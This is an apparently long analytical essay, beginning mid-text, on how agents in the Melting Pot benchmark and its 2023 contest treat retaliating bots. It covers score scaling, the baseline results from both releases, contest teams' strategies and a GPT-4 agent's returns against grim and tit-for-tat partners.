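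This scaling can hide an agent's provocation when the exploiter also provokes the bots. The table uses returns from the first release's eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where one agent joins seven grim reciprocators. A3C is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| | Two-strikes bots | Hair-trigger bots |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent's return | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| A3C agent's return | 52.3 | 32.9 |
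| Exploiter's return | 60.8 | 36.8 |
| A3C agent's score | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The A3C agent's return was 37% lower with the less forgiving bots, but its score rose slightly because the exploiter's return fell even more. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude the agent coped equally well with both kinds of bot.

Other agents sometimes outscore the exploiter. In the first release's Clean Up scenario with two suspicious reciprocators, the exploiters earned 256.1 each, while one group of agents that had never met the bots earned 271.7. AIcrowd hosted the 2023 Melting Pot contest, and its notice *Evaluation Score Update* explains that the contest at first used the returns of the random agent and the exploiter as the ends of its scoring scale. On that scale, the better group would have scored 1.07. The organisers then switched to the lowest and highest baseline returns, which would give that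 group 1 and the exploiters 0.93.

Coins has the opposite problem, at the bottom of the scale. Agapiou and colleagues report that the random agent's return there was far below zero, which is around what two defectors usually earn. Every trained agent therefore looked good by comparison, but when the researchers watched the agents play, they found that none of the evaluated methods had learned to cooperate.

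A rough calculation shows how large the distortion could be. At the coin rate used earlier, about 170 coins of the agent's colour would appear in an average episode. An agent that collected nothing while its partner took every coin would lose about 340 points, and two perfect cooperators would earn about 170 each. On a scale from −340 to 170, a return of zero scores about 0.67. If the best agent in the scenario also earned about zero, a return of zero would score close to 1.

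The random agent probably did so badly with the reciprocating bots partly because it provoked them by wandering onto mismatched coins, which the harsh bots punish at once. The bottom of the scale in those scenarios may therefore be the return of an agent that was punished almost constantly. Provocation can't explain scenario 5, where the bot should never take the agent's coins, although Agapiou and colleagues describe the problem as affecting all the Coins scenarios.

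Averaging over scenarios also hides the effects of provocation. The summary chart for the second release gives each algorithm one score per game. Under the earlier assumptions of 50 encounters and pure moves, an agent that always cooperates would average about 88 points over the ten two-player Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, and one that always defects would average about 92. These averages also assume that the bot in scenario 7 stops cooperating halfway through. In the four scenarios with grim or tit-for-tat bots, the cooperator would average about 146 and the defector about 55. The defector's overall average is still higher because it scores more against partners that cannot be provoked or that never retaliate.

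### What the bots earned

The background per-capita return, which Leibo and colleagues propose as a check on harm to the bots, partly fills this gap. In the first release, the bots earned more on average with "prosocial" agents, which had an incentive to help others because they had trained on the average reward of all the players instead of their own. The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their part.

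Leibo and colleagues also measured how equally the bots' rewards were distributed. If there are *m* bots and *r*ᵢ is bot *i*'s return, with negative returns counted as zero, their measure is

*Q* = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| ÷ (2*m* Σᵢ *r*ᵢ)

*Q* is 1 when all the bots earn the same. In Chicken, reward-sharing agents greatly raised the bots' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found one of these agents to exploit. A two-player game has only one bot, so *Q* is 1 whenever that bot earns anything, regardless of how the agent treated it.

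These analyses leave out every scenario in which the focal agents are the majority, because those scenarios have too few bots for a good sample. This excludes the Clean Up scenarios with one or two reciprocators. The analyses include the first release's grim reciprocators, which are the majority in their scenarios, but the charts combine all the scenarios in each game.

An agent can also produce a high background return without treating a bot well. In the earlier two-player Chicken example, the bot earns far more from an agent that provokes it once and then gives way than from one that always plays dove, while the provoking agent earns less. An evaluator needs both the focal and background returns to tell kindness from submission after a provocation. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the two returns game by game and argues for looking beyond the focal return.

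### The first release, scenario by scenario

Leibo and colleagues published raw returns for A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. V-MPO was then among the strongest methods on single-agent benchmarks, and OPRE was designed for games with several players. Each algorithm also had a reward-sharing variant. The table gives average returns per focal agent in six scenarios with retaliating bots.

| First-release scenario | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | A3C, shared reward | OPRE, shared reward | V-MPO, shared reward | Exploiter |
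|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma 4: two-strikes | 52.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 60.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma 5: hair-trigger | 32.9 | 30.5 | 24.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 36.8 |
| Chicken 4: hair-trigger | 30.1 | 26.2 | 24.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| Stag Hunt 2: hair-trigger | 39.3 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 24.0 | 27.7 | 25.7 | 53.8 |
| Clean Up 4: one reciprocator | 35.7 | 76.8 | 65.8 | 144.9 | 124.9 | 250.5 | 160.3 |
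| Clean Up 5: two suspicious reciprocators | 53.5 | 134.4 | 81.8 | 194.4 | 150.6 | 271.7 | 256.1 |

Each algorithm had only one training run per game, so a small difference between two columns may be luck. A pattern that holds for all three algorithms is more convincing.

The two Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios are the most useful pair because their bots differ only in how many defections they tolerate. An agent that always cooperated should earn the same in both. The reward-sharing agents' returns changed by at most 1 point between the two. All three selfish agents and the exploiter earned much less with the less tolerant bots, so they almost certainly provoked them.

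The size of the drop also fits steady defection. In this release, an agent earned 4 points for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. A steady defector can exploit a two-strikes bot one more time than a hair-trigger bot, which adds 3 points per bot, or 21 points across seven bots. The exploiter lost 24.0 points and the A3C agent lost 19.4. OPRE and V-MPO lost less (16.3 and 9.2 points), perhaps because they met fewer bots or carried more mixed inventories.

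Hair-trigger bots might also have provoked one another by accident, which would lower returns even for an agent that did nothing wrong. The reward-sharing agents faced the same bots and lost almost nothing, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility. Their 8 or 9 points are about what an agent would earn from three encounters of mutual cooperation, so they may have met too few bots for widespread retaliation to affect their scores.

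Agents that provoked the bots earned three times as much as agents that cooperated, probably because of a rule that the second release dropped. Under that rule, only the player with the smaller reward left the map for 200 steps after an encounter, while the other stayed and kept its inventory. A defector that met a cooperator could therefore carry the same red resources straight to the next bot. Two cooperators tied when they met, and the one that had fired the beam stayed, so a cooperative agent that was slow to fire could spend much of the 1,000-step episode off the map.

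An agent with quick reactions could still have scored more by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues write that an episode typically had about four rounds in which the players returned and met again. If an agent met all seven bots in every round and always fired first, it would earn 84 points by cooperating. Steady defection would earn at most 49 from the hair-trigger bots, because they would cooperate only in the first round. The exploiter earned 36.8, so it seems to have carried out the lower-scoring strategy fairly well.

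The scores in these scenarios can't usefully be compared with those in the scenario with unconditional cooperators. The A3C agent scored 52.3 against the two-strikes bots but only 30.9 against seven unconditional cooperators. Retaliation can't raise the return of an agent that exploits its partners, so the two sets of bots must have differed in some other way, such as how quickly they started encounters.

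The Chicken results are harder to interpret. The selfish agents again earned more than the reward-sharing ones, and the exploiter earned 36.4 with the grim reciprocators compared with 98.9 with unconditional doves. But two agents visited the grim reciprocators and only one visited the doves, and even the reward-sharing agents earned less with the grim reciprocators. Retaliation may therefore account for only part of the exploiter's lower return.

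In Stag Hunt, the reward-sharing agents appear to have avoided provoking most of the bots. They earned between 24.0 and 27.7 with the grim reciprocators, but only 2.4 to 6.6 in another scenario where all seven bots always played hare, because they kept playing stag anyway. If the grim reciprocators had all switched to hare early on, the agents' returns would probably have been nearly as low. However, two agents visited the grim bots and could also earn reward from each other, which complicates the comparison.

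The reward-sharing agents' low returns with the hare players also suggest that this restraint was a fixed habit. An agent that responded to its partners would have switched to hare after a few failed encounters. The selfish agents may have done this, since they earned between 20.8 and 28.6 in that scenario. Leibo and colleagues explain that the reward-sharing agents had learned only to cooperate with one another in training, so partners that defect could exploit them.

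Sharing rewards helped most in Clean Up. When seven selfish agents trained together, they earned almost nothing because nobody cleaned the river. An agent that shares in everyone's reward benefits from apples that others eat, so it has a reason to clean. Agents that had learned to clean also met the conditional cleaners' requirement, without needing to understand that these bots would stop cleaning if the agents did.

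With one reciprocator, the selfish agents earned between 35.7 (A3C) and 76.8 (OPRE). The bot cleaned only while another player was cleaning, so some of these agents must have fired the cleaning beam occasionally, though not necessarily to get the bot's help. With two suspicious reciprocators, even a random agent earned 42.0, not far below A3C's 53.5, presumably because random actions sometimes include cleaning.

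### What the exploiters learned from retaliation

The exploiters trained with the retaliating bots, so they provide a different kind of evidence. They spent a billion steps with a partner that punishes every defection, which should have given them a good opportunity to learn restraint if agents can learn it from punishment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this training made surprisingly little difference against the hair-trigger bots. The exploiter earned only 12% more from them than the A3C agent, which had never trained with them. It earned 80% more with unconditional cooperators, where it only had to get better at exploiting its partners. Together with the large drop between the two grim scenarios, this suggests that the exploiter became better at exploiting partners but didn't learn to hold back.

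The way the agents valued future reward may explain why. They used a discount of 0.99 per step, so reward from the next round, about 200 steps later, had only 13% of its full weight. With this release's payoffs, cooperating with a grim reciprocator is better than defecting if

3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ

which means that δ, the weight of the next meeting, must be at least one third. On this calculation, a perfect learner with the exploiter's discount would still have chosen to defect. Retaliation that spread to other bots could have reached the exploiter sooner and made defection less attractive, but evidently not by enough. This exploiter's failure is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach restraint.

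The results in Clean Up were more encouraging. Six selfish exploiters that trained with one reciprocator scored 160.3 each, compared with 0.0 for seven selfish A3C agents that trained without it and 35.7 for A3C agents that met the bot only in the test. To score that high, the exploiters must have learned to keep at least one of them cleaning for much of the episode. Exploiters that trained with three bots that never cleaned scored 0.0, so having unfamiliar partners was not enough to raise scores.

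Conditional help may have been easier to learn from than grim punishment because the agents could recover from their mistakes. Over many episodes, an agent can repeatedly gain and lose the bot's help and learn which action restores it. With a grim reciprocator, an agent has only one chance per episode to keep the bot cooperating, so an agent that almost always defects early on rarely experiences what it would have gained by waiting.

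The exploiters still did not learn the best group behaviour. The reward-sharing V-MPO agents earned 250.5 with the same reciprocator, 56% more than the exploiters. Leibo and colleagues attribute the exploiters' poor results in Clean Up to their selfishness and suggest that exploiters that share rewards within the group might give a better upper limit.

The experiment by Eccles and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since selfish agents cooperated only while they trained with reciprocating partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich, who introduced Coins in *Maintaining Cooperation in Complex Social Dilemmas Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), built a partner that cooperates first, retaliates when exploited and later forgives. It estimates how much the other player has gained by defecting and punishes for long enough to cancel that gain. Melting Pot's Coins bots punish for a set time instead,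 so an agent may lose more or less than it gained by defecting.

### The 2022 baselines

For the second release, Agapiou and colleagues trained updated versions of the three algorithms and renamed A3C "ACB", for Actor-Critic Baseline. They ran each one three times per game. ACB did best on average, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. In the first release, the order had been V-MPO, OPRE and A3C. They think ACB improved mainly because they added a component that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm handles partners better.

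Reward-sharing agents again scored lower than selfish ones overall. But this time they did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and they were the only agents to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well across the whole suite, a method would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation.

The change in the rules may explain the reversal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second release, both players leave the map and start again after every encounter, so a defector can no longer carry the same inventory from one bot to the next, and a cooperator no longer risks being the only one removed. The reward for exploiting a cooperator rose from 4 to 5, which should have favoured the selfish agents, so the new removal rule was probably the more important change. The researchers did not test the rule's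 effect separately, and the scenarios and training setup also changed.

Whatever caused the difference between the two releases, an agent could earn more by provoking grim reciprocators in the first but should not be expected to in the second. Any claim that "selfish agents do better against retaliating bots" should therefore specify the release.

The Coins result is the clearest evidence of provocation among the 2022 baselines. Agents that collect coins of either colour will provoke all four reciprocating bots. They had trained with partners that did the same, so an agent that collected only its own colour would have ended up with fewer coins, and no partner would have become more cooperative in return.

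It is less clear whether these agents noticed the punishment. An agent that ignores colour behaves the same way before, during and after a sanction, so it looks indifferent. The agents may also have recognised the bot's defection and responded in the way that had worked in training, where they had met only partners that always took every coin, and the best reply was to do the same.

The second release's exploiters did no better than a random agent in several scenarios, but they beat it in every scenario with grim, tit-for-tat, corrigible or Coins bots, or with Clean Up's conditional cleaners. This doesn't show that they learned restraint, because an agent that defected in every encounter would also earn far more than one that wandered about and collected a random mix of resources.

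The two-player games would be a fairer test of learning under punishment than the first release's Prisoner's Dilemma. Their encounters are probably close enough together for cooperation with a grim reciprocator to be worthwhile even at the rate the agents discount future rewards, so discounting would not explain why an exploiter kept defecting.

### Reading the learning curves

Agapiou and colleagues present the results for individual scenarios as learning curves. Each curve shows the average return of the agents' saved copies over the three runs, and the standard deviation. The project's code repository, by Leibo and colleagues, includes a notebook for viewing the results.

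A single curve gives little information about how an agent treated the bot, but reading two together can give more. The table gives expected totals for three simple kinds of agent in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, again with 50 encounters and pure moves.

| Agent | Scenario 3: hair-trigger bot | Scenario 8: corrigible bot |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 150 | 0 |
| Always defects | 54 | 50 |
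| Cooperates with the first bot, and punishes the second once before cooperating | 150 | 145 or slightly less |

If an agent's returns in the two scenarios are about equally low, it probably defects whatever its partner does. A high return in scenario 3 and a very low one in scenario 8 suggest that the agent's restraint is a fixed habit, like that of the reward-sharing agents in the first release's Stag Hunt. An agent that does well in both has probably learned to respond to its partner. Real episodes are longer and involve mixed inventories, so the ratio of the two returns is more useful than the exact totals.

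If an agent's return with unconditional cooperators rises during training while its return with hair-trigger bots falls, the simplest explanation is that it is learning to defect. If both returns rise, the agent may only be getting faster at collecting resources and starting encounters, which increases its reward whether or not it cooperates.

The standard deviation needs careful interpretation because it describes variation between only three runs. If two runs learned to cooperate with a hair-trigger bot and one learned to defect, the average would be about 118 points, but no single run would have scored close to that. Plotting the runs separately would make it easier to see whether any of them learned restraint.

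### Methods that model their partners

The 2022 baselines had to learn about partners indirectly, through what their networks retained. Some newer methods try to represent the other players explicitly. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Clean Up, and tests its learners with teammates that have pre-trained policies.

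After a sanction, a model of the partner could help an agent recognise sooner that the bot's behaviour had changed and choose a better reply, such as dove in Chicken or cooperation with tit-for-tat. The model could also help before any provocation, but it would be based on much less evidence, and the agent would have good reason to hold back only if it had learned from other partners that some cooperators retaliate. Developers who want to test for this should report which kinds of reciprocator the agent met in training, and show its first encounters with each bot separately from those that follow a sanction.

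## What entrants in the 2023 Melting Pot contest did to reciprocating bots

The baseline agents learned how to treat other players through training alone. Entrants in the 2023 Melting Pot contest could also read the rules of many of the bots in advance and program their agents accordingly. Several teams did so and described their strategies, so a reader can check what those agents would do after a sanction instead of inferring it from a score.

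### How the contest worked

The Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran the contest for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each team submitted agents for four substrates: the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, Territory: Rooms and Allelopathic Harvest. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries, and berries of the most common colour ripen fastest.

The organisers published 22 scenarios for teams to develop their agents on. Eight of these had reciprocating bots, with grim reciprocators in three Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and conditional cleaners in five Clean Up scenarios. The organisers held out another 51 scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues report three rounds of evaluation.

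| Phase | Teams | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 73 | 22 public | 4 |
| Practice | 23 | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 |
| Final | 23 | All 51 held-out | 80 |

Eight teams beat the best baseline in each phase. In the final, a team could enter up to three submissions, and its best counted. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the contest data, reports that eight weaker submissions played only 20 episodes per scenario.

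Teams competed on the focal per-capita return, scaled against the baselines. According to AIcrowd, the organisers averaged these scores within each substrate and then across the four substrates. *Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the event, describes the substrates as settings where agents must cooperate to earn a high return, for instance by "sanctioning defectors". The organisers, Trivedi and colleagues, set a weaker condition for choosing scenarios, requiring only that an agent *could* achieve its goals while promoting everyone's welfare. A scenario can meet that condition and still give an agent a higher return for exploiting the bots.

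### Five approaches to the Prisoner's Dilemma

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes entries from five of the top six teams. Their agents differed greatly in how they treated the grim reciprocators.

| Team | Method | Choice of resources | Planned response to a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | Red whenever any is visible | None |
| rookie | Learning combined with preset strategies | Each player collects only red or only green | None |
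| Tess-v1 | Reinforcement learning with altered rewards | Green | None |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Green | Red, after repeated defections |
| MeltingTeam | Reinforcement learning with altered payoffs | Green | None |

An agent from Marlshmallows collects two resources of one colour and then heads for the nearest available player. If it has picked up two red resources, it holds three red and one green, so it defects with 75% probability. Its choice never depends on what a partner did earlier, so it is classed as indifferent by design in the terms used for judging conduct after a sanction.

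The agent's log could still look like an attempt at repair, because the agent takes green resources when it sees no red ones, and red ones become scarce once the bots retaliate.

Team rookie wrote that the k-strikes bots encouraged defection. Defecting can indeed be worthwhile when an agent meets each bot only a few times, although this is less likely if retaliation spreads. The team was more worried about its agents defecting against each other, so it prevented the defectors from starting encounters. Two of its defectors could therefore never have an encounter with each other, but a cooperator could still fire at a defector and end up worse off.

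MeltingTeam believed that the ideal agent would cooperate with focal agents and defect against the bots. It found the two too hard to distinguish using images, so it chose pure cooperation, because this earned the focal agents more on average than pure defection. In training, the team replaced the game's payoffs with 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for everything else, so agents gained nothing by exploiting other players.

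Both teams had read the scoring rule correctly. When a focal agent defects against a cooperating teammate, it gains 2 points and the teammate loses 3, so the team's total falls by 1. Defecting against a cooperating bot also gains the agent 2 points, but the bot's loss doesn't count, so the team's total rises by 2. Only the bot's later retaliation gives the team a scoring reason not to defect against it.

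MeltingTeam may have unintentionally trained its agents to exploit the bots slightly. Resources were running out, so the team penalised agents for collecting more than one. An agent that collects one green resource holds two green and one red, and defects with a probability of one third. Against a bot with six green and one red, it would earn about 3.19 points per encounter, compared with 2.84 if it held the same inventory as the bot. The bot would earn 0.60 less than if their inventories matched. If only a red majority counts as a defection, the agent's inventory would never provoke a grim reciprocator.

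Tess-v1 also changed the rewards. Its agents received 1 for collecting a green resource, lost 1 for collecting a red one, and received 30 for a cooperative interaction. The team used a discount of 0.95 per step, which reduces the weight of any reward received after the 50 steps off the map to less than 8%. An agent trained on the game's own rewards with that discount would have almost no incentive to avoid retaliation. Tess-v1's agents didn't need that incentive to cooperate, because their altered rewards made cooperation worthwhile immediately.

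Only monkey_king programmed its agent to respond to defection. The agent collects five resources, tries to cooperate, and switches to red after five defections, much like a grim reciprocator with *k* = 5. It should never provoke the bots on purpose. If they defect anyway, it loses about 5 points before switching, since it earns 0 instead of 1 in each of five encounters.

In the public scenario with six focal agents and two bots that always defect, an agent with 20 random encounters would meet those bots between five and six times on average. If the rule counts defections by any player, most of monkey_king's agents would exhaust their tolerance late in an average episode and begin defecting against one another.

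### The winner's weak game

Trivedi and colleagues report that a hard-coded entry won the contest. They describe it as finding routes, avoiding other players' beams and running tests to recognise teammates, which matches Marlshmallows. All eight submissions they profiled had low estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the winner was the weakest of them.

The winner's agents met one another as well as the bots, so in scenarios with many focal agents, their preference for red would have lowered the score even if no bot had retaliated. Two agents that each defect with a probability of 75% earn about 1.69 points from an encounter, whereas two players with five green pick-ups earn 2.84. Working out how much the bots' retaliation contributed would require separate scores for the grim scenarios.

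Tešić and colleagues looked for such differences with a statistical model. The organisers had tagged each scenario with the social demands it makes, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, and the model uses seven of these tags. It predicts an entry's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by multiplying seven factors:

predicted score = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*₇

If a scenario has a given demand, the factor is the entry's estimated ability to meet it. Otherwise, it is the entry's "base chance", which is the same for every absent demand.

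The winning entry has a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416, while an entry by another team has a base chance of 0.806 and a reciprocity ability of 0.834. The model therefore predicts that the winner will score higher than the other entry in a scenario with none of the seven demands (about 0.29 versus 0.22) but much lower in one that demands only reciprocity (0.14 versus 0.23).

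All three of the winning team's submissions had reciprocity estimates of about 0.41, lower than any other team's. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit. The pattern supports them, but the term "reciprocity ability" overstates what the model estimates. The model uses only scores, with no record of what an agent did before or after a sanction. It also doesn't separate the effects of the substrates, so if many of the scenarios tagged for reciprocity were Prisoner's Dilemma ones, the low estimate may only reflect the winner's poor performance in that game. The data also can't isolate responses to punishment, because the tags for sanctioning and teaching marked exactly the same scenarios.

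### Getting the conditional cleaners to work

In Clean Up, two teams' agents began by identifying their teammates by position, since the rules allowed them to communicate only through actions. The Marlshmallows agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others only ate. The monkey_king agents formed a line by step 30, counted themselves and divided the work according to their number.

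The Marlshmallows cleaners could also leave the river. The first left after seeing at least two other players in the water during the past 20 steps, and the second after seeing three. Each also left after 20 steps without seeing dirt. A cleaner in the orchard went back to cleaning after three steps without seeing an apple.

These numbers suit some conditional cleaners better than others. The cases below use the first release's thresholds and, for the resident group, the lower of the two plausible values.

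| Bots | Others each bot needs to see cleaning | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One reciprocator | 1 | The bot joins, one agent leaves, and the bot and the other agent carry on |
| One suspicious reciprocator | 2 | The bot joins, one agent leaves, and the bot then stops |
| Five suspicious reciprocators | 2 | The bots join, both agents leave, and the bots keep one another going |

monkey_king's plan has the opposite weakness. When it has only two agents, one eats and the other cleans when apples are scarce. If the five suspicious bots need to see two cleaners, a single agent can't start them, and the agents miss the scenario's best opportunity.

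In the *Appendix*'s example, a single focal agent was enough to start the bots, and all the agents then switched permanently to eating apples. The organisers wrote that this did not necessarily lead to an anti-social outcome.

Getting the bots to start cleaning and then leaving could reasonably be called coordination. The bots would earn almost nothing if nobody cleaned, so getting them to start leaves them no worse off than if they had stayed idle. When five bots are already at the river, an agent that joined them would add nothing to the harvest. Leaving also doesn't break any condition the bots impose, so it isn't a provocation.

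The distribution of the work is harder to defend. A focal agent that only cleans earns no apples, but its teammates' apples raise its team's average score. The bot cleaning beside it gets no such benefit. An agent and a bot that keep cleaning together at least share the burden equally, but when all the agents eat and leave the river to the bots, they exploit a rule that was meant to protect the bots from free-riders.

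The bots' return alone isn't enough to answer the question in this game. A bot that cleans only when its partners do will stay at the river if they help steadily, so it might earn less with conscientious partners than with unreliable ones. Counting the steps each side spends cleaning would be a better measure.

The other three teams relied less on recognising other agents. Tess-v1 rewarded recent cleaners whenever any agent ate an apple, and MeltingTeam gave each agent the group's average reward plus a bonus for removing dirt. Team rookie trained its agents with a selfish player present and penalised them for lingering where there was nothing to do. Agents like these can meet a conditional cleaner's condition just by cleaning, whether or not they have learned what that condition is.

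### Removing the bot

The organisers also compared the focal agents' returns with those of the bots and watched videos of the top 12 submissions. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and that this problem was particularly severe for hard-coded entries.

The clearest example comes from Territory: Rooms, where two focal agents first removed the only bot in the game and then shared the territory between them. The bot had no chance to retaliate, so even an agent that had learned to avoid sanctions could favor this strategy.

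The example doesn't show what the bot had done. Territory's public scenarios include aggressors as well as bots that do nothing, and attacking an aggressor may be self-defence. But the write-ups show that some teams planned to attack bots regardless of what they did. Marlshmallows had its agents fire their claiming beams in a fixed sequence at the start, classify any neighbour that didn't do this as a bot, and hunt bots that came within reach. Team rookie used a painting pattern for recognition and thought that players in this game should be "extremely aggressive".

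monkey_king's agents were more restrained at first. Between steps 35 and 100 they guarded their own rooms, repainted walls only after someone else had painted theirs, and fired at players that broke in. From step 200 they invaded neighbouring rooms that looked mostly unclaimed. An evaluator who watched only the opening would see a reciprocator, though its later attacks needed no provocation.

### What the organisers would change

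Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. They had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not allowed for people writing programs to exploit it. They also thought ranking teams on each substrate separately would have stopped a team from winning through a few strong games. They recommended scoring entries on several measures of welfare.

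The second lesson is that a high average can hide a poor score in one game. Scores could exceed 1, so a team with 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.4 would average 1.3 and beat a team that scored 1.2 in every game. The organisers checked the ranking with a mean that discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs, and the order held, though the gaps narrowed. That check reduces the effect of unusual episodes, but it doesn't penalise a team whose agents consistently do badly in one game.

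Separate rankings would not have protected the bots, however, because a team can exploit them in every substrate and rank well in all four. The third lesson matters most for this problem. The background per-capita return is the obvious measure to add, though Clean Up shows that using it would need some care.

### What "held out" meant

The organisers also suspected that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended. The held-out scenarios came from the same distribution as the public ones, with changes to details such as the number of focal agents and the mixture of bots. Entrants knew what kinds of bot to expect, though not which combination they would face. Team rookie's remark about k-strikes bots describes one strategy chosen with the bots' rule in mind.

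Teams also got some feedback from the test scenarios. The 12 practice scenarios were among the 51 used in the final. The practice phase lasted ten days and AIcrowd allowed two submissions a day, so a team could try up to 20 versions and keep the best. Teams never saw the bots' code for these scenarios, but they could learn which changes raised their scores.

This limits what the zero-shot rule can establish, because a developer can still study similar bots and write down the right response. Trivedi and colleagues attribute much of the hard-coded approach's success to this kind of repeated refinement. If such an agent handles a grim reciprocator well, it does so because its developer understood the bot, so the result is poor evidence that the agent could work out an unfamiliar partner's rule from that partner's behaviour.

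Access to the bots did not always help. MeltingTeam added pre-trained bots from the evaluation scenarios to its training, found that they slowed training without helping much, and left them out of its final entry. A published rule is probably most useful to someone who can turn it directly into code.

A stricter test could hide the type of rule from entrants as well as the scenario. For example, the public bots might count defections while the hidden ones forgive a defector after several green encounters. The organisers could then compare each entry's results on familiar and unfamiliar rules. They could also vary numbers such as the strike limit or the cleaning threshold between episodes, which would make a fixed response, like leaving after seeing two cleaners, less reliable.

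Any such test needs new scenarios for each contest. Trivedi and colleagues said they would release all the scenarios, including the 51 held-out ones, in Melting Pot's public repository. Releasing them lets other researchers check the results but also lets later entrants prepare for those bots. Google DeepMind plans to add more social interactions and scenarios to the suite, which could serve as hidden tests only until they are released.

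The organisers planned a contest for the following year for agents based on language models, using Concordia, a framework for simulating social situations. The new contest would not have the pixel maps that Marlshmallows and monkey_king relied on, but teammates could still recognise one another by an agreed phrase instead of a line along a wall. If the ranking again counted only the focal agents' returns, entrants would have the same reason to look for such a signal.

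## How language-model agents respond to retaliating partners

A language model can play a Melting Pot game without being trained on it. Developers can put the rules and a record of past encounters in its prompt, and the model can use that record to adjust to a sanction without changing its weights. Its training data also contains a great deal of writing about cooperation and revenge, including descriptions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

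### A GPT-4 agent in Melting Pot

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built on a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Software turns the image into a list of coordinates for the model, the model decides what to collect, and a path-finding program works out the steps. The program avoids resources of the wrong colour where it can, so this agent should defect by accident less often than one that steers itself.

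After each encounter, the model estimates what the bot was carrying from its own inventory and reward. It then writes a guess about the bot's strategy in ordinary language, uses that guess to predict the bot's next inventory, and chooses its own. Each guess has a value *V*, which starts at 0 and changes after every prediction:

new *V* = *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a guess once its value reaches 0.7, which takes four correct predictions in a row (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76). Until then, it keeps writing new guesses and refining the better old ones. One wrong prediction lowers even a guess with the maximum value of 1 to 0.4, so an unexpected sanction should make the agent reconsider at once.

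This method has a weakness with grim reciprocators. Until the agent defects, the guesses "it always cooperates" and "it cooperates until someone defects" predict the same moves and so receive the same value. The model must also pick an inventory to counter the bot's predicted move, and in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma the best counter is always red. The prompt does tell the model to consider long-term consequences, but the rest of the procedure can work against that instruction.

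The table gives average rewards over five episodes. The three simpler agents also use GPT-4 but don't test guesses about their partner. OPRE is the reinforcement-learning method from the Melting Pot baselines, and its scores come from Agapiou and colleagues.

| Scenario and bot | Hypothetical Minds | Three simpler GPT-4 agents | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unconditional cooperator | 78.7 | 77.3 to 87.2 | 102.5 |
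| 2: unconditional defector | 21.9 | 22.1 to 24.0 | 34.5 |
| 3: hair-trigger grim reciprocator | 31.6 | 25.2 to 29.2 | 36.3 |
| 4: two-strikes grim reciprocator | 27.8 | 28.0 to 30.7 | 38.1 |
| 5: tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 33.9 to 42.2 | 37.4 |
| 6: noisy tit-for-tat | 46.7 | 40.3 to 42.0 | 47.8 |
| 7: switches to defection unprovoked | 20.9 | 24.9 to 28.4 | 38.3 |
| 8: corrigible, then tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 30.1 to 36.8 | 38.7 |
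| 9: corrigible, then noisy tit-for-tat | 45.3 | 34.7 to 40.6 | 46.7 |

In scenario 0, where the bot may be either a cooperator or a defector, Hypothetical Minds scored 40.6 and OPRE 67.2.

The scores suggest that Hypothetical Minds usually provoked the grim reciprocators. If both players picked up six resources of one colour before each of 18 encounters, steady defection would earn about 77 points against an unconditional cooperator and 27 against a hair-trigger bot, while mutual cooperation would earn about 51. The agent actually scored 79 with the cooperator, 32 with the hair-trigger bot and 53 with tit-for-tat. It therefore seems to have exploited the cooperator and cooperated with tit-for-tat, but provoked most of the hair-trigger bots early on.

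The agent may have sustained cooperation with a hair-trigger bot in one episode. Cross and colleagues report a standard error of 4.7 for the hair-trigger score, several times that of most other scores in this game. Four episodes at 27 points and one at 50 would give the reported mean of 31.6 and a standard error of 4.6, but this is only an inference from totals. The agent might also have misjudged the bot's inventory, concluded that the bot had defected, and retaliated against a partner that was still cooperating.

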